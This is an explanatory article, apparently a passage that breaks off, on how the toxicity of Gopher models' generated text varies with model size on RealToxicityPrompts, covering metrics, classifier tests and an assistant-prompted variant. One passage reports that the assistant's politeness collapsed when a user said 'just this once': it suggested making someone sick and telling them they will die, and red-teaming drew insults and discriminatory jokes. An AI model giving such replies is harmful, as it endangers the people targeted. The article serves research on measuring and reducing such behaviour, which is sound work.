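# How the toxicity of generated text changes with model size: DeepMind's Gopher analysis on RealToxicityPrompts

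## What was measured, on which models, and how

In 2021, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Alphabet, used the six models of its Gopher family to measure whether larger language models write more toxic text than smaller ones. It published the results that December in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). When given a toxic prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, though the increase levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not increase with model size.

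A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write, it picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models in this test were base models, trained only to predict text, with no later training to turn them into assistants. The prompts also had no sample conversation before them to set a polite tone. Given a rude half-sentence, a base model continues it with whatever its training data made likely after similar words, rather than replying or declining to finish it.

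### Six models, one body of text

The Gopher models range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and the family is named after the largest. They all use the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, but some of their training settings differed.

| Model | Layers | Tokens per batch | Maximum learning rate | Parameters stored in | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
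| 44M | 8 | 0.25 million | 0.0006 | 32 bits | not listed |
| 117M | 12 | 0.25 million | 0.0006 | 32 bits | not listed |
| 417M | 12 | 0.25 million | 0.0002 | 32 bits | 7.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.25 million | 0.0002 | 32 bits | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 7.1B | 32 | 2 million | 0.00012 | 16 bits | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 280B | 80 | 3, later 6 million | 0.00004 | 16 bits | 6.3 × 10²³ |

DeepMind trained each model on 300 billion tokens of MassiveText, a collection it built for the purpose from 2.35 billion documents, almost all in English. Web pages that DeepMind collected itself supplied 48% of the training tokens and books 27%. News and C4, an existing set of web text, supplied 10% each, and the rest was computer code and Wikipedia. DeepMind filtered out sexually explicit pages, junk and duplicates. It left toxic text in, partly because some uses, such as detecting toxicity, require a model trained on such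 text.

The main strength of the design is that all the models were trained on the same data and the same number of tokens, so neither can explain a difference in toxicity between the 44M model and the 280B one. Models from different developers differ in training data as well as in size, and a model trained on more abusive text can be expected to generate more of it.

Other things still varied with model size. A bigger model does more arithmetic for every token, so training compute rose with the parameter count, and the 280B model took about 49 times as much compute to train as the 7.1B model. Rae and colleagues therefore claim to isolate the joint effect of parameters and compute, which is the most this design allows. They also used lower learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters) and larger batches (the amount of text used for each update) as the models grew. The four smallest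 models, trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 250,000, went through 1.2 million updates each, compared with 150,000 for the 7.1B model and fewer than 100,000 for the 280B model.

DeepMind made two more changes starting with the 7.1B model. It capped the gradient, the signal that drives each update, at a quarter of the limit it used for the smaller models, because training at that scale was less stable. It also stored the parameters in a 16-bit number format to save memory. An update can be too small to change a 16-bit number, and the team later found that many of Gopher's parameters had gone for long stretches without changing. This handicap affects only the two largest of the six models, and it begins at the size where the toxicity curve levels off. It probably doesn't explain the levelling off, though the design can't rule that out. The 7.1B model was still plainly better at its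 main task than the 1.4B model, with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word in a passage from a book, rising from 62.1% to 68.5%.

The spacing of the sizes matters more. From 44M to 7.1B, each model is about three to five times as large as the one before, but the next model, at 280B, is nearly 40 times as large. No model between those two sizes was measured, so "levelling off near 7.1B" means that the two largest models had about the same toxicity. The results would look the same if toxicity rose and then fell somewhere around 50B parameters. DeepMind also trained the 280B model only once, because of the expense, so we don't know how much its results would change with a different random start.

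### The classifier and the prompts

DeepMind scored the generated texts with Perspective API, because each model produced hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read. Perspective API is an online classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built to help moderators of comment sections. It launched in 2017 and has had over 1,000 partners since, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. The classifier takes a text and returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation, and DeepMind adopted this definition.

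The Perspective score is meant to give the probability that a text is toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that the classifier is more certain about a text scoring 0.7 than one scoring 0.5, but the higher score doesn't mean the text is nastier. "More toxic" in the Gopher results therefore means "more likely to be toxic, according to Perspective". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents the tool's biases and its history of unannounced retraining. Perspective goes out of service after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

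The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), a set of 100,000 sentence beginnings. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from a large collection of English web pages linked on the forum site Reddit. They split the pages into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest for toxicity with Perspective. Then they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. The even draw was necessary because only 2.1% of the documents in the collection score 0.5 or more, so a plain random sample would have consisted almost entirely of harmless sentences.

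The last step was to split each sentence in the middle. The first half became the prompt, and Perspective scored the two halves separately. For example, the invented sentence "Anyone who watched the debate last night knows that the senator is a lying idiot" would yield the prompt "Anyone who watched the debate last night", which is harmless, although the whole sentence is not. Many toxic sentences produced non-toxic prompts in this way. Half the sentences score 0.5 or more by construction, but only about 22,000 of the prompts do. These count as toxic, and the other 77,000 or so as non-toxic. Prompts average about twelve tokens, so they gave the models little context.

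Gehman and colleagues ran five models on these prompts. Toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, but given 25 attempts, the models also wrote at least one toxic continuation for between 44% and 60% of the non-toxic prompts. The rate was highest for GPT-1, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, and was 50% for GPT-3, which is about 1,500 times as large. This doesn't show that larger models are less toxic, because the two models also had different training data. GPT-1 learned from a collection of books with a good deal of toxic language in it, and GPT-3 from a different mixture. Training models of different sizes on the same data removes this problem.

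Welbl and colleagues, also at DeepMind, applied the method to one 1.4-billion-parameter model and several attempts to make it less toxic. Removing toxic documents from the training data reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. Under the strictest filter, the share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% to 41%. The filtering also made the model worse at text by and about marginalised groups, and human raters disagreed with many of the high scores that remained. There was still little evidence on how toxicity changes when the model grows but the training data stay the same. Gehman and colleagues had compared the small and medium versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, which share their training data, and found similar toxic behaviour in both.

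### From prompt to score

To save computation, Rae and colleagues began with about 10,000 of the 100,000 RTP prompts. Testing the 280B model on this sample took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, four-fifths of what it took to train the 417M model from scratch. The full set would have taken roughly ten times as many.

The model generated 25 continuations for each prompt. Because a language model samples its words at random, the same prompt can produce harmless text on one attempt and an insult on the next, so a single continuation is weak evidence of what the model tends to do. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25, and two of the three summary metrics depend on that number.

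Each continuation could be up to 100 tokens long, compared with 20 in the original RTP procedure. Welbl and colleagues had found that 20 tokens are often too few to tell whether a text is toxic, and that Perspective agreed better with human raters on longer samples. They also found that a fixed limit can cut a word short. For example, "assembly" cut after three letters becomes a swearword, which can trigger the classifier. The Gopher team therefore generated longer continuations and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end.

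The models generated text by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. At each step, this method selects possible next tokens, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities total at least 0.9. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that after "The soup was" a model gives "cold" 0.50, "hot" 0.30 and "good" 0.15, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 0.05. The first two total only 0.80, so the method also keeps "good" and discards the rest. This preserves variety while excluding improbable tokens, which tend to make text incoherent. It may also exclude insults that have a low probability. All six models used the same p, so their toxicity levels can be compared with each other, but the absolute levels are specific to this setting.

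Perspective then scored each continuation without its prompt, because a toxic prompt would raise the score of a civil continuation. The team grouped the scores by prompt toxicity, either into toxic and non-toxic with a threshold of 0.5 or, to see a trend more clearly, into four bins from very low to high.

In a separate run, each model generated 25,000 texts without a prompt, using the same length limit and sampling. These texts give an idea of what a model produces by default, and they can be compared with samples of the training data, which the team scored with the same tool.

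Each model generated 250,000 continuations (25 for each of 10,000 prompts) and 25,000 unprompted texts, for a total of 1.65 million texts across the six models. If the 10% sample mirrors the full set, about 2,200 of the prompts are toxic, and they account for 55,000 continuations per model. That is plenty for estimating an average, but a metric that counts prompts is less precise. If 90% of the 2,200 prompts meet some condition, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models could easily be chance.

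Rae and colleagues also ran the procedure on their own 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4 instead of MassiveText, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The C4 model tests how much the training data matter at a fixed model size. GPT-2 provides a comparison for Gopher under the same procedure. The figures that Gehman and colleagues published for a smaller GPT-2 come from 20-token texts and are not comparable with Gopher's.

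### Three ways to sum up the scores

Three metrics summarize the quarter of a million scores. Average toxicity is the mean score over all continuations in a group. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

A hypothetical example shows how they can differ. Two models each continue the same prompt five times, rather than 25, to keep the arithmetic simple.

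| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the five continuations | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Average toxicity | 1.30 ÷ 5 = 0.26 | 1.95 ÷ 5 = 0.39 |
| Highest score | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| At least one score of 0.5 or more? | yes | no |

Model B is more toxic than model A by average score, but less toxic by expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. Model A's text is usually mild and occasionally offensive, while model B's is always slightly toxic. Over many prompts, expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, and toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. If model A, whose highest score on this prompt is 0.60, had a highest score of 0.40 on a second prompt, its expected maximum toxicity would be (0.60 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.50 and its toxicity probability would be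 one in two.

Toxicity probability also becomes less sensitive as it approaches 1. Suppose each continuation of a toxic prompt independently has the same chance q of scoring 0.5 or more. The chance of at least one such score in 25 continuations is then 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, which is 0.88 for q = 8% and 0.99 for q = 16%. Doubling the rate of toxic continuations therefore raises the metric by only 11 points in this case. The metric depends just as much on the number of continuations. At q = 2%, it is 0.40 with 25 continuations but 0.18 with ten, so repeating the measurement with fewer samples will give lower figures for the same model.

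## How the toxicity of generated text changed with model size

### Average toxicity after a prompt

Continuations were more toxic on average when the prompts were more toxic, and this rise was steeper for larger models, up to about 7.1B parameters. Rae and colleagues published these averages only as charts, so there is no exact figure for the increase in average toxicity from the 44M model to the 7.1B model.

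"Scaling Language Models" claims growth in toxicity with model size only for toxic prompts. A line plotting continuation toxicity against prompt toxicity can get steeper if it rises for toxic prompts and does not change for mild ones, and the published figures for non-toxic prompts show no overall rise. The paper's statement that toxicity does not increase with size is about text written without a prompt. A non-toxic prompt can still lead a model towards an insult, because it is often the first half of a sentence that turned nasty in its second half. The 280B model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 38% of the non-toxic prompts. Without a prompt, the corresponding figure for 25 texts was 15%.

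Continuations were less toxic than their prompts at almost every level of prompt toxicity. This may only be because most text is mild, so a continuation that moves away from a toxic prompt will usually be milder.

The team also printed one continuation from each model for the same prompt, an unfinished sentence that calls an American politician a racist and a sexist and stops just before another noun. The prompt has a toxicity score of 0.86.

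| Model | Score | Content of the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 44M | 0.10 | Muddled praise for a different public figure |
| 117M | 0.12 | A list of harmless occupations, then election news |
| 417M | 0.30 | Two more insults, then a digression on health care |
| 1.4B | 0.59 | Two more insults, then similar labels for a rival politician |
| 7.1B | 0.45 | Two more insults, a remark that all this is great, then talk of a podcast |
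| 280B | 0.67 | Three more insults and an argument that the man is a bigot |

The two smallest models stop following the sentence and write something bland instead. The 280B model keeps to the subject and tone until the end. These are single samples the team picked, and another sample from the same model could have scored quite differently. They illustrate the trend but are very weak evidence for it, and the 7.1B model even scores below the 1.4B one.

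### The two metrics that show no clear trend

Rae and colleagues also reported expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, for their own six models and for two others.

| Model | Expected maximum: toxic prompts | Expected maximum: non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum: no prompt | Toxicity probability: toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: no prompt |
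|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 117M | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 417M | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 7.1B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 280B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 1.4B trained on C4 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
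| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The Gopher analysis finds no clear trend with size in the prompted columns, so its main finding rests on the average. For toxic prompts, though, expected maximum toxicity rises from 0.70 to 0.76 between 44M and 417M and then stays about the same. Toxicity probability rises to 0.91 at 1.4B, falls to 0.87 at 7.1B and ends at 0.89. Someone who saw only these columns might conclude that toxicity stops growing at 417M or 1.4B, well before the 7.1B that the averages suggest.

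Noise is one possible reason. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in a similar test of models built at Anthropic. Average toxicity rose smoothly with model size, while the other two metrics did not. They attributed this to taking a maximum or applying a threshold before averaging, which gives both metrics large standard deviations.

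Chance in the sampling explains less in Gopher's case, because Askell and colleagues had only 500 toxic prompts and the Gopher sample had about 2,200. In the models that Gehman and colleagues tested, expected maximum toxicity had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across toxic prompts. With that spread and 2,200 prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.006, a tenth of the rise from 44M to 417M. The four-point drop in toxicity probability from 1.4B to 7.1B is also more than four times its standard error. Chance in the sampling can explain gaps of 0.01 but not these larger changes, although training the same model again might have given somewhat different figures.

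How the metrics work is a better explanation, since toxicity probability barely changes once it is close to 1. If every toxic prompt has the same chance of producing a toxic continuation, and the 25 continuations are independent, the reported probabilities imply that each continuation has a 7.3% chance of being toxic at 44M, 9.2% at 1.4B, 7.8% at 7.1B and 8.5% at 280B. The 7.1B model would then have produced fewer toxic continuations than the 1.4B model, which is hard to reconcile with an average that rises until about 7.1B.

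Independence is a safe assumption, because a model draws each continuation separately. Equal chances are not, since some toxic prompts invite an insult far more strongly than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the toxic prompts invite insults weakly and half strongly:

| | Chance per continuation, weak half | Chance per continuation, strong half | Share of all continuations that are toxic | Toxicity probability |
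|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 4% | 12% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Larger model | 3% | 24% | 13.5% | 0.77 |

The larger model produces about 70% more toxic continuations, yet its toxicity probability is lower. In the smaller model, 96% of the strong prompts already have at least one toxic continuation among their 25, so doubling the rate for those prompts barely raises the toxicity probability. The slight fall in the rate for the weak prompts lowers it by more. It is unknown whether the Gopher models behaved like this, but the example shows that the average and the other metrics can move in opposite directions without any measurement error.

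Expected maximum toxicity has a similar weakness on toxic prompts, because the highest of 25 scores is usually high already. Askell and colleagues found that their models' scores fell into two clusters, a large one near zero and a smaller one near the top, and that larger models produced a greater share of texts in the upper cluster. Each additional text in the upper cluster raises the average score, but hardly changes the maximum if one of the 25 texts is already there.

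The average is therefore the better metric for comparing model sizes on toxic prompts. The other two metrics measure the worst text a user would see after many attempts. A later benchmark, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), reports all three but uses ten continuations per prompt, so its worst-case figures are not comparable with Gopher's.

### Text written without a prompt

Without a prompt, all six models wrote text that was, on average, slightly less toxic than their training data. The team measured the training data's toxicity using passages of up to 100 tokens, drawn from 200,000 documents and weighted to match the training mixture.

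| Text | Mean score | Median score | Share above 0.5 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.8% | 0.296 |
| 44M | 0.079 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 0.240 |
| 117M | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.6% | 0.241 |
| 417M | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.6% | 0.241 |
| 1.4B | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.5% | 0.240 |
| 7.1B | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.4% | 0.192 |
| 280B | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.4% | 0.223 |

Without a prompt, neither the average toxicity nor any of the other metrics rises appreciably with model size, and the two largest models have the lowest values on nearly all of them. Rae and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model does not amplify the toxicity of its training data.

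The comparison between model sizes is more reliable than the comparison with the training text. Nucleus sampling may have kept some insults out of the models' texts. The training passages came from random places in documents, whereas a model without a prompt starts at the beginning of a document. Both differences affect all six models alike, so they may explain part of the gap between 0.098 and 0.075, but not why toxicity didn't increase with model size.

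The two sets of unprompted figures are not quite consistent. If 0.6% of the 44M model's texts score above 0.5, a random set of 25 should contain at least one such text 14% of the time, but the reported toxicity probability is 20%. For the 280B model, the expected figure is about 10% and the reported one is 15%. The reported figure is higher than expected for all six models, so the team may have used different samples or trimmed the texts differently.

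In other models, toxicity can increase with size. When Gehman and colleagues compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2, the medium model was more toxic without a prompt, with a toxicity probability of 0.45 against 0.33 for the small one. On toxic prompts, the medium model was slightly less toxic, at 0.85 against 0.87.

### Training data compared with model size

Changing the training data affected toxicity as much as changing the model size. On toxic prompts, the 1.4B model trained on C4 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the same-sized model trained on MassiveText. That gap is as wide as the range across the six Gopher models, even though the largest has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Rae and colleagues infer that training data probably matters more than scale.

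The Gopher paper also describes the C4 model as the least toxic on every measure, but in five of the six columns at least one model trained on MassiveText has an equal or lower figure. For example, the 44M model has the same expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts and a lower toxicity probability. GPT-2 does have the highest figure in every column.

GPT-2 also had by far the most toxic training data. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in its training set score 0.5 or more for toxicity. The equivalent figure for MassiveText is 0.6%. The effect shows mainly when the models write without a prompt, where GPT-2's toxicity probability is 0.42, against 0.19 for the 1.4B Gopher model. After toxic prompts the probabilities are almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.91. This is partly because they have little room left to rise, but expected maximum toxicity is also close, at 0.77 and 0.76.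 Toxic prompts seem to produce toxic text even from a model trained on little of it.

Welbl and colleagues estimate that 0.6% of C4 documents are toxic, the same share as in MassiveText, so this share can't explain why the C4 model did better than its MassiveText counterpart. They also mention that C4 was filtered with a keyword list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs, so a model trained on it would have seen fewer of the words that raise Perspective scores the most. Books, which make up 27% of MassiveText, are another possible explanation. Books and computer code had the highest toxicity scores of all its sources, although for code this may only reflect the classifier's uncertainty about an unfamiliar kind of text. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models.

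Welbl and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly by keeping the model size at 1.4B and changing only the data. Their mildest filter removed 15% of the C4 documents and lowered expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.72 to 0.58, a drop more than twice the range across the Gopher sizes. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and lowered it to 0.47. These figures probably overstate the benefit of filtering, because the researchers used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the results. The generated texts were also only 20 tokens long, so the absolute values don't apply to Gopher.

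All these comparisons use metrics that respond weakly to changes on toxic prompts. The effect of size is clearest in the average, but Rae and colleagues did not report an average for the C4 model's continuations. We can safely say that training data can matter as much as a very large change in size. It probably matters more, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Whether larger models follow the prompt more closely

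Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models are more "faithful" to the toxicity of their input. If so, the difference in toxicity between continuations of toxic and non-toxic prompts should grow with model size. Another possible explanation is that larger models are more inclined to write toxic text whatever the prompt, in which case toxicity should also rise with size after non-toxic prompts and with no prompt.

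The gap in toxicity between text generated after toxic prompts and after non-toxic prompts widens with model size. In expected maximum toxicity, it is 0.27 at 44M, then 0.28, 0.29, 0.29, 0.33 and, at 280B, 0.32. The increase from 1.4B to 7.1B comes from milder text after non-toxic prompts (0.47 down to 0.42), not from more toxic text after toxic ones, which a general inclination to toxicity wouldn't produce. In toxicity probability, the gap stays between 0.46 and 0.48 up to 1.4B and is 0.51 in both of the largest models. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) reports similar behavior in the BLOOM models, which respond more steeply to prompt toxicity at 3 billion parameters than at 1.1 billion.

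Text length seems unlikely to explain why larger Gopher models score higher after toxic prompts. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a Chinese and English language model, reports that Perspective's scores seem to increase with sentence length, and therefore scores only the first complete sentence of each continuation. If larger Gopher models wrote longer texts, their scores might rise for that reason alone. But longer texts should also raise the scores after non-toxic prompts, and those scores are no higher at 280B than at 44M. To explain the rise, length would have to grow only after toxic prompts.

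So the evidence favours Rae and colleagues' explanation, but "faithful" can mean two things. A model might match a prompt's hostile tone, or it might just be better at staying on the subject and reusing the prompt's words, whatever they are. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 swore more after prompts that contained swearwords, though the correlation was weak (0.17), and they suggested copying as one way for toxicity to spread from prompt to continuation. The example of the insulted politician fits the second meaning, because the smallest models lose track of the sentence's subject rather than answering the insult politely. Better coherence alone would produce the steeper line, and the Gopher measurements can't distinguish it from tone matching. Researchers could try to separate the two by scoring the same continuations for something unrelated to toxicity, such as whether they keep to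 the prompt's topic, and checking whether that score rises with model size at the same pace.

*GLaM* (2021), which describes a family of Google models, compares model continuations with human ones, which the Gopher analysis does not. The toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, while the original human-written continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. Gehman and colleagues had found the same weak negative relation in the human text, with a correlation of −0.08.

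The negative relation is largely a product of how Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences. They selected them by the toxicity of the whole sentence, so when a highly toxic sentence has a mild first half, the second half must be toxic. The relation therefore doesn't show that people, unlike models, write less toxic continuations after more toxic prompts. A fair human baseline would need sentences that nobody had selected for toxicity.

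## Larger models as toxicity classifiers and as prompted assistants

### Recognising toxic comments

The larger Gopher models wrote more toxic text after toxic prompts, but they were also better at recognising toxic text. Rae and colleagues tested this second ability on CivilComments, a public archive of comments from news sites. Crowd workers had read each comment on its own and voted on whether it was toxic.

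Rae and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting, and gave the models no extra training for the task. Each example consisted of a comment, a question asking whether it contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and the answer "yes" or "no". The team drew equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples at random from the CivilComments training set. The prompt ended with a new comment and the same question, without an answer.

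The team took the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the result for "yes" as the comment's score. If "yes" had a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.05, the score was 0.03 ÷ 0.08 = 0.375. The team scored 10,000 comments from the test part of the archive and calculated the AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so leaning towards "yes" on every comment doesn't lower a model's AUC if it leans further on the toxic ones.

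The smaller models did about as well as guessing, or worse. The 280B model reached about 0.76 with 20 examples in the prompt. If about 8% of the test comments were toxic, which is typical of the archive, the standard error is about 0.01, so random sampling of test comments can't explain the gap. The team didn't try to improve the wording or the choice of examples, and a better prompt might have raised the score.

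An AUC of 0.76 is too low for a moderator to rely on. Suppose that 8% of comments are toxic, that the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments form two bell curves of equal width, and that a moderator sets the threshold to catch half the toxic comments. Only about one flagged comment in five would be toxic, compared with about three in four at an AUC of 0.94. Classifiers trained to detect toxicity do reach 0.94. Askell and colleagues report that figure for the open-source detector they used, which was trained on comments from the same archive, and Rae and colleagues cite 0.97 for Perspective.

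The small models probably did poorly more because of the prompt format than because of difficulty recognising toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on text labelled as toxic or harmless. The model trained on their full data reached AUCs between 0.84 and 0.91 on four test sets. Those sets differ from CivilComments, but a model of this size can evidently learn to recognise toxic text. The Gopher test measures this ability together with a separate skill, learning the task from 20 examples in a prompt.

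### Errors about particular groups

The 280B model also made different mistakes about different groups of people. Rae and colleagues tested it on another 10,000 comments from a subset of CivilComments labeled with the groups each comment mentions, and calculated three AUCs for each group.

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the group. A low value means the model sorts these comments badly.
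- **Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC** compares non-toxic comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value means harmless text about the group often scores higher than real abuse elsewhere.
- **Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC** compares toxic comments that mention the group with non-toxic comments that don't. A low value means the model misses abuse involving the group.

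BPSN AUC was low for Muslims, so the model too often marked harmless comments about them as toxic. It also missed too many toxic comments about atheists, as shown by a low BNSP AUC for that group. (The caption of the paper's chart reverses the meaning of a low BPSN AUC, but the main text has it right.) An overall AUC can hide both errors because most comments mention neither group. The team ran this test only on the 280B model, so it's unknown whether the errors shrink or grow with model size.

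### Language models as classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent comparison, Yue's *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), also uses CivilComments. It compared language models with the crowd's majority vote on up to 1.25 million comments, of which 7.6% were toxic. The prompts included the rating question and definitions but no labelled examples. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

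| Labeller | Comments flagged | Toxic comments found | Non-toxic comments flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own judgement | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own judgement | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, top-rated comments | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, top-rated comments | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-rated comments | 7.5% | 35.6% | 5.3% | 0.30 |
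| Gemma 3 27B, top-rated comments | 7.5% | 31.2% | 5.5% | 0.26 |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |
| Detoxify-unbiased, a trained classifier | 7.6% | 73.2% | 2.2% | 0.71 |

With no set number of comments to flag, the two Claude models flagged about three times as many as the crowd did. For the "top-rated" rows, Yue ranked the comments by each model's score and flagged the highest-scoring ones, matching the number the crowd had flagged. This improved the models' agreement with the crowd, but a single human rater still agreed more closely with the other raters. The trained classifier did much better, though its figure may be too high because it was trained on labels from this archive and Yue took the comments from the training file.

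Yue doesn't report AUCs, but under the bell-curve assumption used above, the top-rated figures correspond to about 0.83 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B. The samples differ, so the comparison with Gopher's 0.76 is rough. Still, an 8B model now seems to do at least as well without examples as the 280B model did with 20. Size isn't the only factor, since the 27B Gemma model did worse than the 8B Llama.

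Part of the gap between the models and the crowd comes from wrongly flagging non-toxic comments that contain "you" or a related form. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with none of these words, but 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. When Yue replaced "you" with "they" in harmless replies deep in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28% to 20%.

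Language models do better on some other data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostile posts about AI, GPT-5.4-mini reached a kappa of 0.72 with human labels, the best of eight models. The models had the study's full definition of toxicity and its rules for borderline cases, which probably helped. *Optimus* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 90% for classifiers built from LLaMA-2-Chat, against 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged.

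The older tools do worst on text unlike their training data. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested Perspective and language models on posts from the Chinese site Weibo about romance games. Perspective had an F1 of only 0.45, and the language models did much better. But a small model can compete with suitable training data. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), fine-tuned models such as BERT, a small language model from 2018, slightly outperformed large language models, while Perspective did no better than guessing.

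Unlike the Gopher model tested, most of these models were trained as assistants. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models detected toxicity better than the base models they came from. Gopher's 0.76 came from a base model, so the same model might have scored higher after such training.

### Gopher with an assistant prompt

Rae and colleagues also tested whether toxicity still rises with size when a model is prompted to act as a polite assistant. They put a sample conversation of about 800 tokens before the user's message. It introduces an AI assistant called Gopher that is "respectful, polite and inclusive", and shows it answering factual questions, declining to give a political opinion and avoiding a sexist analogy. They call the result Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which has the same parameters as the base model.

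To get things a user might say for this test, the team took RTP sentences that contained a question mark and cut everything after the question mark. It chose 2,000 of these questions, 500 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Each model wrote 25 replies of up to 100 tokens to every question, or 50,000 in total, and Perspective scored them.

With the assistant prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117M upwards it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues also compared each model with the 44M one on highly toxic prompts (scoring above 0.66). The prompted models' toxicity stayed near the 44M level at every size, while the base models became more toxic as they grew.

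The Gopher paper's suggested explanation is that larger models take better account of the prompt, which now includes an instruction to be polite. This fits the earlier finding that larger base models follow a toxic prompt more closely. In both cases the larger model would be continuing its prompt more faithfully, and the assistant conversation is a civil one.

But the inputs and the sampling settings changed along with the assistant prompt. The base models continued half-sentences, many of which break off just before an insult, whereas Dialogue-Prompted Gopher replied to complete questions. It also sampled with p = 0.8 instead of 0.9, which rules out more of the improbable words. Neither change obviously favours large models, but replies to questions might not become more toxic with size even without the assistant prompt. Checking this would require giving the base models the same questions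 without that prompt, and the paper reports no such test.

The model's politeness was also easy to overcome. In one published conversation, a user asks how to make someone's life hell, and the model replies that this sounds unkind. The user says it's OK just this once, and the model suggests making the person sick and telling them they are going to die. In a parallel project, DeepMind used Gopher to write hostile questions, which led Dialogue-Prompted Gopher to insult the user and repeat discriminatory jokes from its training data. Some replies mentioned the rule against a topic before breaking it. The RTP questions therefore measure how the model responds to rude users, but are weak evidence of how it responds to users who are trying to get harmful text out of it.

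### A similar experiment with the same prompts

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic filled part of this gap by using the same RTP prompts with and without an assistant conversation. Their seven models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens of the same data, mostly filtered web pages and books.

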